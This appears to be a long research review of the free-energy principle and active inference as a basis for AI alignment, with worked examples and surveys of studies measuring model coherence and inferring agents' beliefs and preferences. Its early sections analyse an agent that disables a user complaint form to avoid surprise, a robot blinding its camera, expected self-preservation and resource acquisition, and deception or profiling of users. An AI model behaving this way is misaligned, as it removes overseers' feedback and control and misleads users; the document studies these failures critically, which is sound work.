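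The safety constraints raise a similar difficulty. Wen wants to write them into the agents' prompts as "immutable", but when prediction errors persist, the system is supposed to create new agents with different preferences and initial beliefs. Something other than free energy would have to ensure that the new agents keep the old constraints. Wen also expects the agents to develop strategies for preserving themselves and acquiring resources, and asks future researchers to watch what obsolete agents do to survive.

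### Replacing the reward

In *The Missing Reward*, Wen (2025) argues that people currently have to design a reward for each new task and repair it whenever an agent exploits a gap in it. An agent that minimises free energy would supposedly not need these designed rewards, because its goals would come from its own model of the world.

The paper illustrates this with an imaginary laboratory assistant that compares three plans when a mixture unexpectedly turns acidic. Measuring the acidity and correcting it gradually has a G of 0.2, asking a human has 0.4 and adding a base immediately has 0.6. Wen's assistant always takes the plan with the lowest G, so it chooses the first and never asks the human. If it instead chose by the standard softmax rule, without a factor to sharpen the differences, it would add the base immediately 27 per cent of the time.

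The assistant is careful because its preference table contains entries such as "avoid spilling corrosive reagents". As with any active-inference agent, someone has to supply those entries, and they are rewards in another notation. An assistant whose table lists spills but not toxic fumes would ignore fumes, so Wen's objection that reward engineers have to anticipate every hazard applies to this assistant too.

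Wen answers that language models already have common-sense knowledge and could apply a general preference, stated in ordinary language, to hazards that nobody listed. This might work, but the same model could also use that preference to calculate a reward, so the benefit would come from the model's knowledge and not from replacing reward with free energy. Wen describes the paper as conceptual and acknowledges that agents which form their own objectives raise alignment concerns.

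### Removing the surprise instead of the problem

An agent can make its observations match its preferences by improving the world or by interfering with what it observes. Suppose an agent has written a report that it believes is good with probability 0.8. The user will complain through a feedback form if the report is bad, and the agent's preferences give "no complaint" a probability of 0.9. The agent can send the report as it is, switch off the form and then send the report, or correct the report before sending it, which always makes it good.

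| Plan | Expected surprise | Expected information gain | G | G if "no complaint" has a preference of 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send the report, leave the form on | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Switch off the form, send the report | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Correct the report, leave the form on | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

With the weaker preference, the agent leaves the form on because the report would give it information. This offers some protection against tampering, but not when the preference is stronger or when the agent's model already predicts a bad report with certainty. The agent also scores correcting the report and silencing the user equally, since both guarantee the observation it prefers.

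Reward-maximising agents have the same fault. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, Kiefer (2025) cites the example of a cleaning robot that turns off its camera to avoid seeing mess. Kiefer also imagines a powerful text predictor that commandeers resources to make its inputs easy to predict, and adds in a footnote, "In polite circles, this is called 'active inference'." Kulveit and colleagues asked whether ordinary training would produce such a tendency, but an agent that plans by G has it by design.

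A designer can reduce the problem by giving the agent preferences about hidden states instead of observations. The agent would then prefer a good report, and switching off the form wouldn't make the report better. The agent would still depend on its own model to judge which reports are good.

### Learning what people want

*Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues, 2024) proposes an agent that learns the structure of a person's model of the world, including the person's preferences, and then acts to fulfil those preferences. The paper defines a person's well-being as ln p(d), the log probability that the person's own generative model gives to what they experience. Harm is the negative of this, −ln p(d), which is surprise.

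Da Costa and colleagues use Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people, as an example. The agent's expected free energy, G, has only two terms, the KL divergence of the harm it predicts from a preferred distribution of harm and the ambiguity of its observations about harm. The designer chooses a preferred distribution that makes low harm more probable than high harm. Da Costa and colleagues add that the agent could refine this distribution as it learns, but the designer still has to choose the initial distribution and how the agent learns. If the agent's actions affect several people, the designer also has to decide how to combine their well-being, for example by counting each person equally and independently.

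The definition of harm causes trouble when what surprises a person differs from what is bad for them. Someone who thinks an evening alone and an evening with friends are equally likely has an average surprise of 0.69 nats per evening. If an agent arranges for that person to spend every evening alone, and the person comes to expect this with a probability of 0.99, surprise falls to 0.01 nats. By this definition, the person is better off. Proponents can reply that a generative model in active inference describes how things should be as well as how they usually are, so a lonely person's model might still favour company. The agent would then have to work out which of the person's expectations are wishes and which are resignation, and both can lead to the same behaviour.

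Da Costa and colleagues warn that an agent with a good model of other people could use it to manipulate or deceive them, and that even a benevolent agent might decide that deceiving people would improve their well-being. They also point out that the proposal depends on the ability to represent agents with different generative models, which doesn't exist yet.

They nevertheless expect agents that minimise G to be cautious. Such an agent avoids outcomes that its preferences make improbable and seeks information when it is uncertain, so it might ask a user to clarify a request before acting. But an agent can also seek information by doing something with bad consequences, as AXIOM did in some games. An agent that seeks information about people may also collect more than they want it to have. Dutta and colleagues warn that efficient questioning could help someone profile users or extract secrets.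 They sketch an objective that rewards information about the task and penalises information about sensitive matters, although a designer would have to specify which matters are sensitive.

Dutta and colleagues also apply the mathematics to attackers who learn about a system's defences from its responses. If the system chooses every refusal from a fixed set of messages, without regard to which defence triggered it, the attacker learns nothing about that defence from the wording. This is a more specific contribution to safety than a general appeal to free energy, but it relies on ordinary information theory, and they have not tested it.

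### Does real motivation need different hardware?

Kiefer argues that a free-energy objective is not enough to make an agent safe. He grants that objectives to reach a target value may be less dangerous than objectives to increase a quantity without limit, and that objectives spread over many local calculations may be harder to exploit. But in his view, a program on a digital computer has no real motivation of its own, whatever it minimises, so it has no grounds for caring about anything beyond its encoded objective. He uses this to explain reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies its objective in a way its designer did not intend.

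Kiefer thinks living things differ from digital computers because random physical fluctuations inside them are part of how they form beliefs and desires. Digital computers suppress such fluctuations to keep their calculations exact. He calls a system "deeply" aligned if it has the right kind of motivation to hold values at all, and he thinks artificial systems would need thermodynamic hardware, which calculates with physical noise, to be deeply aligned. Like Wiese's argument about consciousness, Kiefer's argument about motivation depends on the hardware.

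For safety, the main difficulty is that digital and thermodynamic hardware could produce the same behaviour. If a digital computer used pseudo-random numbers to reproduce the probabilities with which a thermodynamic machine acts, both would exploit a badly chosen objective equally often. The people affected would notice no difference, even if, as Kiefer could answer, the digital machine still lacked values. He also argues that living agents can revise any of their goals, whereas a digital agent cannot escape its basic program. An agent with that freedom might outgrow a bad objective, but it could also abandon a good one.

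Kiefer concedes that deep alignment wouldn't be enough for agents to agree on particular values. They would also need things such as a similar culture and history of learning. He notes that, by his account, plankton are already deeply aligned with human beings.

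## Does low free energy go with internal coherence?

Variational free energy, F, might look like a natural measure of how well an agent holds together, since perception, learning and action can all lower it. But people who call an agent "coherent" can mean at least four different things:

- Its beliefs match what its own model implies, given what it has observed.
- Its parts depend on one another, so that it is more than a collection of separate devices.
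- Its beliefs and choices agree from one situation to the next.
- It keeps up a boundary between itself and its surroundings.

F bears directly only on the first, and even there it is unreliable on its own. F is the KL divergence of the agent's belief from the exact posterior plus the surprise, and only the divergence measures how well the agent has updated. The farmer who became 99 per cent sure of rich soil after a heavy crop had an F of 0.757 and a divergence of 0.16. Suppose a neighbour with the same model brings in a light crop, which has a probability of 0.45, and forms the exact posterior. Her divergence is zero, but her F is 0.799, which is higher than the farmer's even though she reasoned better. The divergence is also relative to the agent's own model, which may be wrong, as it was for the neuron that linked heavy crops to poor soil.

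The other three meanings of coherence need other measures. Two farmers on distant farms who each hold the exact posterior after a heavy crop have a joint F of 1.196, which equals their joint surprise. They could not lower it by talking to each other, so F can be at its minimum in a system whose parts are unconnected. F is also calculated for one belief at a time, so it doesn't show whether an agent would give the same answer if the question were reworded. Finally, the free-energy principle assumes that the system has a boundary, and nobody can calculate the system's F until they have decided where that boundary lies.

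Low free energy could still go along with these other properties in practice, which is something researchers can test.

### Integration among the parts

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, a system is conscious to the extent that its causal structure as a whole exceeds that of its parts. A number called Φ measures this excess. One can use Φ to measure integration without accepting the claim about consciousness.

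Friston, Wiese and Hobson (2020), in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, argued that systems covered by the free-energy principle satisfy the theory's requirements. They argued that such systems are integrated because each internal state encodes a single belief about the outside, which can't be split into parts however many variables it covers. The two farmers are a counterexample. Their beliefs can be written as a single distribution over both fields, but that distribution is just the product of two separate beliefs. The paper also suggested that lowering free energy might raise Φ, and later researchers have tested this in simulations.

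*Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework* (Langer, van Oostrum and Ay, 2024) reports the most direct test. The simulated agent has a round body, two sensors that detect walls and four possible movements: fast forward, slow forward, left and right. It has to move around a racetrack without touching the walls. If it touches one, it can only turn on the spot until neither sensor detects a wall. The agent chooses plans by expected free energy, G, with preferences that favour observations without contact.

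The agent's generative model has 2, 3 or 4 binary internal nodes, so it can distinguish 4, 8 or 16 hidden states. Each node's next value may depend on the present values of all the nodes, which allows integration but doesn't require it. The researchers trained 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps and recorded all the measures every 1,000 steps. They calculated correlations from step 25,000 onwards, by which point the agents had had time to learn.

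Their "free energy" is the negative log of the probability that the agent assigned to its next observation, averaged over 100 steps. The agent updates its beliefs about hidden states by exact Bayesian inference, given its model. All these agents were therefore coherent in the first sense, and the differences in free energy reflect how well each agent's model predicted what it sensed.

One of the four measures of integration, Φ_T, is simple enough to calculate by hand. It is the sum, over all nodes, of the information that the other nodes' present values give about a node's next value, beyond what its own present value and the agent's action give. Suppose two binary nodes have random starting values. If each node keeps its own value, Φ_T is zero. If they swap values at every step, Φ_T is 2 ln 2, or 1.386 nats. An observer who can see both nodes can predict the next step with certainty in either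 case, so surprise is zero in both systems even though their integration differs.

The other three measures come from versions 3.0 and 4.0 of Tononi's theory. They depend on the system's current state and compare the whole system with the same system after the cut that makes the least difference. The researchers also calculated total correlation, which is the sum of the variables' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It detects any statistical dependence, including a node's dependence on its own past, so it is 1.386 nats for both two-node systems.

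| Measure | Relation to free energy across agents | Correlation with surprise at single moments |
|---|---|---|
| Φ_T | Strongly negative with four nodes | – |
| Total correlation | Strongly negative with four nodes | – |
| Φ, version 3.0 | Negative, somewhat weaker | Between 0 and −0.3 |
| Φ, version 4.0 | Weak | Between 0 and −0.2 |
| System φ, version 4.0 | Weak | About 0 |

Lower free energy went with more integration, and the relationship strengthened as the models grew. Langer and colleagues conclude that free energy seems to be related to the integration of information, but not necessarily to the amount of consciousness that the theory ascribes. The official measures take so much computation that they could not test larger models, so the trend is based on three small model sizes.

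The correlation doesn't show that lowering F causes integration. Of the alternatives to F that the researchers examined, the entropy of the agent's model tracked integration most closely, although that entropy involves no direct comparison with what the agent sensed. They interpret low entropy as a sign of structure in the model. More structure could produce both better predictions and more dependence among the nodes without either causing the other.

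Free energy was a very poor guide to whether an agent succeeded at its task. The researchers measured success as the share of steps an agent spent clear of the walls. If free energy were a useful guide, it would have a strong negative correlation with that share.

| Internal nodes | Pearson, all agents | Spearman, all agents | Pearson, success of at least 2% | Spearman, success of at least 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
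| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.08 | −0.06 | −0.31 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.20 | −0.27 |

Pearson correlations measure how well a straight line fits, and Spearman correlations compare rankings. A few agents had very low free energy and spent almost all their time stuck against a wall. Leaving out the agents with success below 2 per cent improves the correlations, but even the best Pearson value, −0.31, accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in success. The free energies alone would not have been enough to identify which agents to leave out.

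Before the main experiment, the researchers had the agents learn all three parts of their generative model at once, but the agents generally ended up repeating a single turn, always left or always right, and their observations became independent of their internal states. The researchers therefore obtained the likelihood table, which links hidden states to observations, by sampling, which left the agents less to learn. They suggest that updating the parts at different speeds might also work. The correlation between free energy and integration therefore comes from agents that had help forming a useful model.

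### Evolved agents and living neurons

In an earlier study, *Phi fluctuates with surprisal*, Olesen, Waade and colleagues (2023) evolved small networks with no explicit generative model. Each network had two sensors, two motors and four hidden nodes, and had to catch or avoid falling blocks depending on the blocks' size. The researchers evolved 50 lines on an easy version of the task and 100 on a hard one, for 60,000 generations each. Average performance and Φ (version 3.0) rose over the generations, while surprise fell.

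That result is less informative than it sounds. Since the networks had no model to calculate surprise from, Olesen and colleagues estimated it from what the networks with perfect scores sensed at the same point in the same kind of trial. A network's surprise was high when its sensations were unusual for a perfect player. This measure will tend to fall as a network's play improves, whatever happens inside the network. Olesen and colleagues accept that it is tied to performance, and attribute its long-run relationship with Φ to both being related to fitness.

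Between the two tasks, however, higher Φ went with higher surprise. In the last generation, the hard task had a median Φ of 0.18 and a median surprise of 0.69, compared with 0.09 and 0.22 for the easy task. Harder tasks seem to require more integration and also to leave agents with more surprise.

Within single trials on the hard task, Φ and surprise were positively correlated in 5,611 cases, negatively correlated in 4,489 and roughly unrelated in 1,532. Both tended to change when the network first detected the block, but Φ rose in some trials and fell in others. This supports a link between new sensory input and changes in integration, but not a fixed direction for those changes. The networks had Markov blankets only because the researchers built them with sensors and motors. They did nothing to maintain those blankets, so they were not a test of coherence in the fourth sense.

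*Bridging integrated information theory and the free-energy principle in living neuronal networks* (2025) reports on cultured neurons that were stimulated repeatedly. Their estimated free energy fell during the experiment, but a proxy for integrated information rose and then fell. This proxy correlated most strongly with how far the neurons' inferred beliefs moved from prior to posterior, and more weakly with free energy. Integration may therefore be highest while a network is still changing its beliefs, and decline once it has little left to learn. If so, low free energy late in learning could accompany either high or low integration.

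### The dark room

The agents that only turned resemble the case described in a standard objection to the free-energy principle, the dark-room problem. The objection is that if living things minimise surprise, they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them.

Suppose one agent turns in place and predicts its unchanging input with a probability of 0.99. Its surprise is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per step. Another agent explores and gives its actual observations a probability of 0.7, so its surprise is about 0.36 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps, the first accumulates about 10 nats and the second about 357. The first agent does far better by this measure, even though it does nothing useful.

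The usual reply is that surprise depends on what the organism's model leads it to expect, and most animals do not expect a lifetime of darkness. In active inference, prior preferences encode these expectations. Suppose the turning agent's preferences assign a probability of 0.05 to "the same view again" and 0.95 to "a new stretch of track". Turning in place then has a surprise of 3.00 nats per step under the preferences. If exploring brings a new stretch on four steps out of five, its average surprise is only 0.64 nats per step. An agent that plans by G also has a reason to leave the room if it expects to learn something outside.

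The reply works, but it requires two concessions. The first is that the preferences must be exempt from learning. Olesen and colleagues call them "goal priors" and describe them as immutable expectations, which evolution is thought to have selected. If the agent revised them as it revises its other beliefs, it would get used to the room. If its preference for "the same view again" rested on 1 count out of 20, then after 180 more steps of turning it would rest on 181 out of 200, and the surprise of another turn would have fallen from 3.00 to 0.10. Something other than lowering F has to keep the preferences fixed.

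The other concession matters more for measurement because it introduces two kinds of surprise, one under the agent's predictions and one under its preferences. The turning agent has very low surprise under its predictions and very high surprise under its preferences. The F that Langer and colleagues measured uses only predictions. Preferences entered their agents through G, which the agents used to choose actions. An agent stuck against a wall could therefore have a very low F while its observations violated its preferences at every step. The agents' preferences also concerned only contact with walls, not going anywhere, so they were not enough to rule out endless turning.

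An agent with a low F may therefore be functioning well, or it may have made its situation trivially predictable. An observer needs to know what the agent is supposed to do to tell which is the case.

### Do a language model's probabilities agree?

Researchers have directly measured the third kind of coherence, consistency across situations, in language models. Their methods come from probability theory, decision theory and statistics, not from the free-energy principle.

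One method treats a model's stated probabilities as betting odds. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a set of probabilities is consistent exactly when it allows no Dutch book, which is a set of bets against it that makes a profit whatever happens. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate session. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, but gave the combined range 0.8167 instead of their sum, 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a unit of each narrow bet and sold a third of a unit of the wide one would be certain to gain 0.011. This is also the smallest amount by which the answers would have to move to become consistent.

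The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold, from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. A standard accuracy score ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But Andrews and Sarkar emphasise that consistency isn't accuracy. A forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150 per cent would be perfectly consistent. This is the dark-room problem again, since a dogmatic forecaster can get a perfect consistency score without knowing anything about the world. Consistency also depended heavily on the prompt, and irrelevant details could make the profit about ten times as large.

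These violations also raise a problem for calculating F from a model's answers. F is defined for a belief q that is a probability distribution, and no distribution gives those three ranges the probabilities the model stated. An observer would first have to replace the answers with a consistent set, which would remove the incoherence before F was calculated.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, came closer to the kind of inference that active inference is about, because the models had to reason about a hidden cause. In one example, several sources report on whether a factory will close, and a model has to judge from a newspaper's record whether it is careful or careless. The correct probability that it is careful is 0.258. The factory will close with probability 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall probability must then be

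0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these numbers in a separate conversation and compared each model's direct answer with the one its other answers implied. The average gap was about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. In log-odds, these gaps were 0.08 and 0.12, and the largest average among the seven models was 0.37, for Claude Haiku 5.5. The gaps nearly vanished when the prompts stated every number and the problem was a simple calculation. They were largest when the prompts described the evidence in words such as "usually" and the claim combined several parts.

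He also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate unstable answers from persistent contradictions. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average gap, 0.26, but the part of the gap due to persistent contradictions was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM. (The part can exceed the whole because the two figures use different averages.) Averaging repeated answers would help with GLM's kind of error but not with Gemini's. These estimates come from only 57 items and have wide margins of error. The most useful finding is that larger gaps went with larger errors within every model, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62, so an overseer can use the gap to flag doubtful answers without knowing the truth. Part of this relationship is automatic, because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth.

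A model's probability estimates can satisfy one law of probability and violate another. On the English questions in *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never rated a combination of two events as more probable than one of them alone, but in 29 to 33 per cent of the tests that varied the size of a cause, their probabilities did not rise or fall as they should. Gemini did make the first kind of error 5 per cent of the time in Korean, Chinese, Arabic and French, as did Sonnet in Japanese. Results also depend on how exact the test is. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) tested estimates of conditional belief against four inequalities and found that at most 0.206 per cent satisfied all of them. The tolerance was one part in a hundred million, so tiny errors counted as violations, which makes the distance from consistency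 a better measure than the pass rate.

### Do its choices agree?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences instead of probabilities. They gave 23 language models pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required a choice. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation to allow for inconsistent answers:

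P(x preferred to y) = N( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is the variance of that utility, and N is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, the other outcome has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the formula predicts that the model will choose x 84 per cent of the time. The better the formula predicts choices that were not used to fit it, the more coherent the preferences are.

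Utilities fitted the choices of larger models better, and those models produced fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The rate of cycles fell below 1 per cent in the largest models, compared with 25 per cent for random choices. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the average value of their possible results. When answering open questions, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time, which still leaves many choices that the utilities don't explain.

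Mazeika and colleagues asked each question with the two options in both orders and averaged the answers. A model that always picks the option listed first then appears indifferent, although its choices contradict each other. The low rate of cycles therefore describes averaged preferences, and single choices may be less consistent. Coherent preferences can also be bad. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

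### Errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether a model fails in the same way each time. They divided error into bias, the error of a model's typical answer, and variance, how much its answers scatter. They defined "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always makes the same mistake and 1 for one whose error comes entirely from variance.

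In the version they used for multiple-choice questions, the error is the average surprise of the correct answer under the probabilities that the model gives. This is the closest any of these measures comes to a free energy. Here y puts all its probability on the correct answer, f is the model's distribution on one attempt, and f̄ is the normalised geometric average over attempts:

average surprise = KL(y ‖ f̄) + E[KL(f̄ ‖ f)]

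The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Consider a question with two possible answers. One model assigns the correct answer a probability of 0.3 on every attempt, while another assigns it 0.9 on half of its attempts and 0.1 on the rest.

| Model | Average surprise | Bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 1.204 | 1.204 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 1.204 | 0.693 | 0.511 | 0.42 |

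The two models have exactly the same average surprise, so that number alone can't reveal which of them is erratic.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned longer or took more actions. When the researchers split the attempts at the same question by length, the longer half was more incoherent, although about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer doesn't fully explain the result. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance, as theory predicts.

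Error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can rise even as the model's answers become steadier. If error falls from 1.0 to 0.5 and variance from 0.4 to 0.3, error-incoherence rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The measure also requires a correct answer for comparison, which many real tasks lack. Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced systems are more likely to fail by behaving inconsistently than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal, but they are extrapolating from models that had already been superseded by late 2026.

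The two studies of scale may both be right, although they seem to conflict. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models are more coherent, but a model can rank simple outcomes consistently and still make scattered mistakes in a long programming task. The studies also disagree about reasoning. Potash compared different wordings of the same question and found no link between the length of a model's reasoning and the consistency of its probabilities. Even within the third meaning, results for one measure don't carry over to another.

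None of these studies calculates variational free energy, and nobody seems to have tested whether language models with lower free energy give more consistent answers. A small-scale test would be feasible with the transformers that Shai and colleagues trained on hidden Markov models. Researchers can calculate the exact posterior for these models and measure how far the belief read from the activations diverges from it. They could then check whether each network's predictions for one letter, two letters and longer sequences obey the laws of probability, and whether the networks with the smallest divergence are also the most consistent.

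## Can an observer measure a system's boundary, preferences and agency?

Calculating a machine's free energy, F, requires a boundary and a generative model. In most of the work so far, a theorist or an engineer supplied both. Some researchers have instead tried to recover them from data, looking for a boundary in the movement of a system's parts and for beliefs and preferences in its behaviour. Others have proposed measures of how much agency a system has.

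### Finding a boundary that moves

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) describes an algorithm that looks for Markov blankets in measurements taken over time of many small parts of a system, such as the temperature, fuel and oxygen supply at 200 points along a burning fuse. It labels each part as environment, boundary or internal, and a part's label can change from one moment to the next. The labels have to change in the fuse example because the flame moves, so each point on the fuse is part of it only briefly.

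The algorithm fits a model with these features:

- A few hidden variables summarise the environment, a few more the boundary, and a few more the inside.
- The environment and the inside influence each other only through the boundary.
- Each measurement depends only on the group of variables that its label selects.
- A part can't go straight from environment to internal. It has to be boundary in between.

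The algorithm lowers a variational free energy by alternately revising the labels and the hidden variables. This free energy is defined for the observer's model of the recording, so a good fit doesn't show that the flame or machine lowers a free energy of its own.

A blanket alone doesn't identify an object, since any stretch of unburnt fuse has one too. Beck and Ramstead therefore prefer the labelling that gives the simplest description of how the whole system moves, a criterion they say comes from outside the free-energy principle. They run the algorithm at least ten times and keep the result with the lowest F.

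| Test system | What the algorithm labelled as an object | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle (five hanging balls) | The moving balls, whichever side they were on | Another common solution made the still balls the boundary between left and right |
| Burning fuse | The flame | Some runs chose the burnt section instead |
| Lorenz attractor (one point on a chaotic path) | The point while it circled on one side | The same point became "environment" on the other side |
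| Simulated cell | Five objects | Two were the membrane at different stages, and two were the nucleus |

These labels mostly agree with how people see the scenes, which is one of Beck and Ramstead's standards. By contrast, an older method with fixed labels picked out the middle ball of the cradle no matter which balls were moving. The Lorenz attractor is a single moving point with no inside, so the newer algorithm found two patterns of motion rather than a thing and its surroundings. With the fuse, the environment's variables tracked the flame's position better than the internal variables did, so finding a boundary doesn't establish which side carries the information.

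None of the four test systems is a trained network. One could record a language model's activations at each token and run the algorithm on them, but this version assumes that the hidden variables change linearly and treats everything else as noise. Beck and Ramstead warn against relying on it for prediction. Any boundary it found in a network would be a hypothesis to test, for example by altering the "internal" activations and checking whether the effects reach the rest of the network only through the "boundary" ones.

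They also count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave alike over time, whatever is inside. The farmer who reads the answer off a chart and the neighbour who works it out would be the same type if they took equally long. So detecting a boundary can support the description claim but not the computation claim.

### Fitting beliefs and preferences to choices

Once observers have chosen a boundary, they can fit an active-inference model to the observations and actions that cross it. In computational psychiatry, researchers build a model that reproduces a patient's symptoms and ask which of its parameters explain them, a method they call computational phenotyping. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, propose applying it to AI systems. The observer writes down the agent's tables with some entries left open, then looks for the entries that make the observed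 choices most probable.

Several sets of entries can fit equally well. The softmax rule usually includes a precision, γ, which controls how strictly the agent follows its scores. If one option scores better than another by Δ, the agent chooses it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−γΔ))

This probability is 0.881 both when γ = 1 and the preference gap is 2, and when γ = 2 and the gap is 1. The observer therefore can't distinguish an agent with a strong preference and loose control from one with a weaker preference and tight control, however often the choice is repeated.

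Active inference partly solves this problem, because an agent's expected free energy also includes information gain, which has a fixed unit. In the earlier example, where an agent can eat a biscuit or read the label on a jar, the first two agents in this table behave identically when the label is always accurate, but differently when it is right 90 per cent of the time.

| | First agent | Second agent | Third agent |
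|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, γ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Preference for the biscuit | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Preference for each label | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.30 |
| How often it thinks the less reliable label is right | 90% | 90% | 65% |
| Probability of reading the accurate label | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Probability of reading the less reliable label | 0.520 | 0.439 | 0.439 |

The third agent has the first agent's precision and preferences but underrates the less reliable label, and it behaves just like the second in both tests. An observer who knew what the agents believed about the labels could tell them apart, but choices alone don't reveal those beliefs. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) describes the same circular problem. An observer has to know an agent's beliefs to infer its preferences from behaviour, and has to know something about its preferences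 to infer its beliefs.

### Reading a machine as a Bayesian reasoner

An observer who can see a system's internal states has more to go on. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, asked when it is at least consistent to treat such states as beliefs. Their "machine" has a set of states, y, a set of inputs, o, and a rule for how each input changes the state. To interpret it, an observer supplies a model of how hidden causes, s, produce inputs, and a map that assigns each state y a belief, q(s|y). When the hidden causes don't change, the interpretation is consistent if

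q(s|y) p(o|s) = p(o|y) q(s|y′)

whenever input o can take the machine from state y to state y′. Here p(o|y) is the probability of the input under the old belief. This is Bayes' rule, and it requires the belief assigned to the new state to be the exact posterior that follows from the old belief and the input.

The condition concerns only the machine's own workings, so reversing a sensor leaves a consistent interpretation unchanged, although it changes the synchronisation map. The condition doesn't require a steady state, and the beliefs can be wrong about the world.

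One of their examples is a counter that goes up by one for every head and down by one for every tail. An observer can interpret it as inferring which of two coins is in use, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time or one that lands heads 25 per cent. Each head then multiplies the odds on the first coin by 3, so a count of 2 stands for odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. But nothing inside the counter favours this interpretation over an equally consistent one in which the coins land heads 60 and 40 per cent of the time and a count of 2 stands for a probability of 0.692.

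A second machine keeps separate counts of heads and tails. It can be interpreted as estimating the unknown bias of a single coin. Every interpretation of the first machine also applies to it, because the difference between heads and tails can be calculated from the two counts. After three heads and one tail, the predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 0.667 under the single-coin interpretation and 0.700 under the 75/25 one.

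Virgo and colleagues show that a machine with finitely many states can have an interesting interpretation only if some input rules out some change of state, so some machines have none. A machine that stores every input it has received, however, has a consistent interpretation for any generative model that allows those inputs, because an observer can assign each stored record the matching posterior. A language model's context stores every input until it overflows, so consistency alone is a much weaker test than the read-outs and interventions that researchers used on transformers.

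### Every behaviour is optimal for something

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), Biehl and Virgo added goals by checking whether a machine acts optimally in some decision problem, given the beliefs its states represent. McGregor and colleagues then asked which combinations of beliefs and goals make a system's outward behaviour optimal, regardless of its internal states. In their framework, an agent's goal is for a "success" event to happen at least once.

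McGregor and colleagues found that every system has at least one interpretation on which its behaviour is optimal. If the behaviour is deterministic, there is also an interpretation on which no other behaviour would be optimal. The observer can suppose the system believes that any departure from its actual behaviour would ruin its chances forever. For example, the observer can attribute this belief to a thermostat that switches on at 19°C. McGregor and colleagues call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'", because it means that optimal behaviour can't distinguish agents from other systems. The proofs are in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

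Their framework also shows how an observer who is wrong about an agent's goal can wrongly attribute a false belief to it. Suppose an agent's first move succeeds with probability 0.9 and takes it to room X, where action A would bring a second success. Otherwise it arrives in room Y, where only action B brings success. The rooms look the same to the agent. If it needs only one success, it should choose B, because it has already succeeded if it is in room X. An observer who thought the agent wanted as many successes as possible would conclude that it wrongly believed it was in room Y.

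McGregor and colleagues don't yet have a way to judge which interpretations are better, though they suspect it involves limits on memory and computation. They note that researchers working on the free-energy principle tend instead to look for a single privileged belief, tied to the environment the system is actually in. This makes the answer more definite, but also makes it depend partly on the environment.

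The theorem also weakens an argument that Wilson and colleagues make for active inference. They hold that an active-inference agent always decides rationally, so any odd behaviour must come from odd beliefs, odd preferences or a bad model. But an observer could say the same of any system. An engineer who built the agent can check its tables, but an observer who has only fitted a model to a language model can't treat the fit as evidence that the language model contains such tables.

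### Empowerment in a two-step maze

Wilson and colleagues define agency as action that comes from beliefs and desires, follows rationally from a model of the world, and can be explained by the agent's internal states. To put a number on it they use empowerment, the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it observes next:

Empowerment = max I(a; o′)

Empowerment is the maximum of I, the mutual information between the action, a, and the next observation, o′, over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. If every action leads to a distinct observation, empowerment in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of actions.

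The agent's T-maze has cheese in one arm and an electric shock in the other, with both arrangements equally likely. The agent has two steps and can enter the left or right arm or visit a cue that shows where the cheese is. If it enters an arm, it is trapped and sees the same thing again whatever it does.

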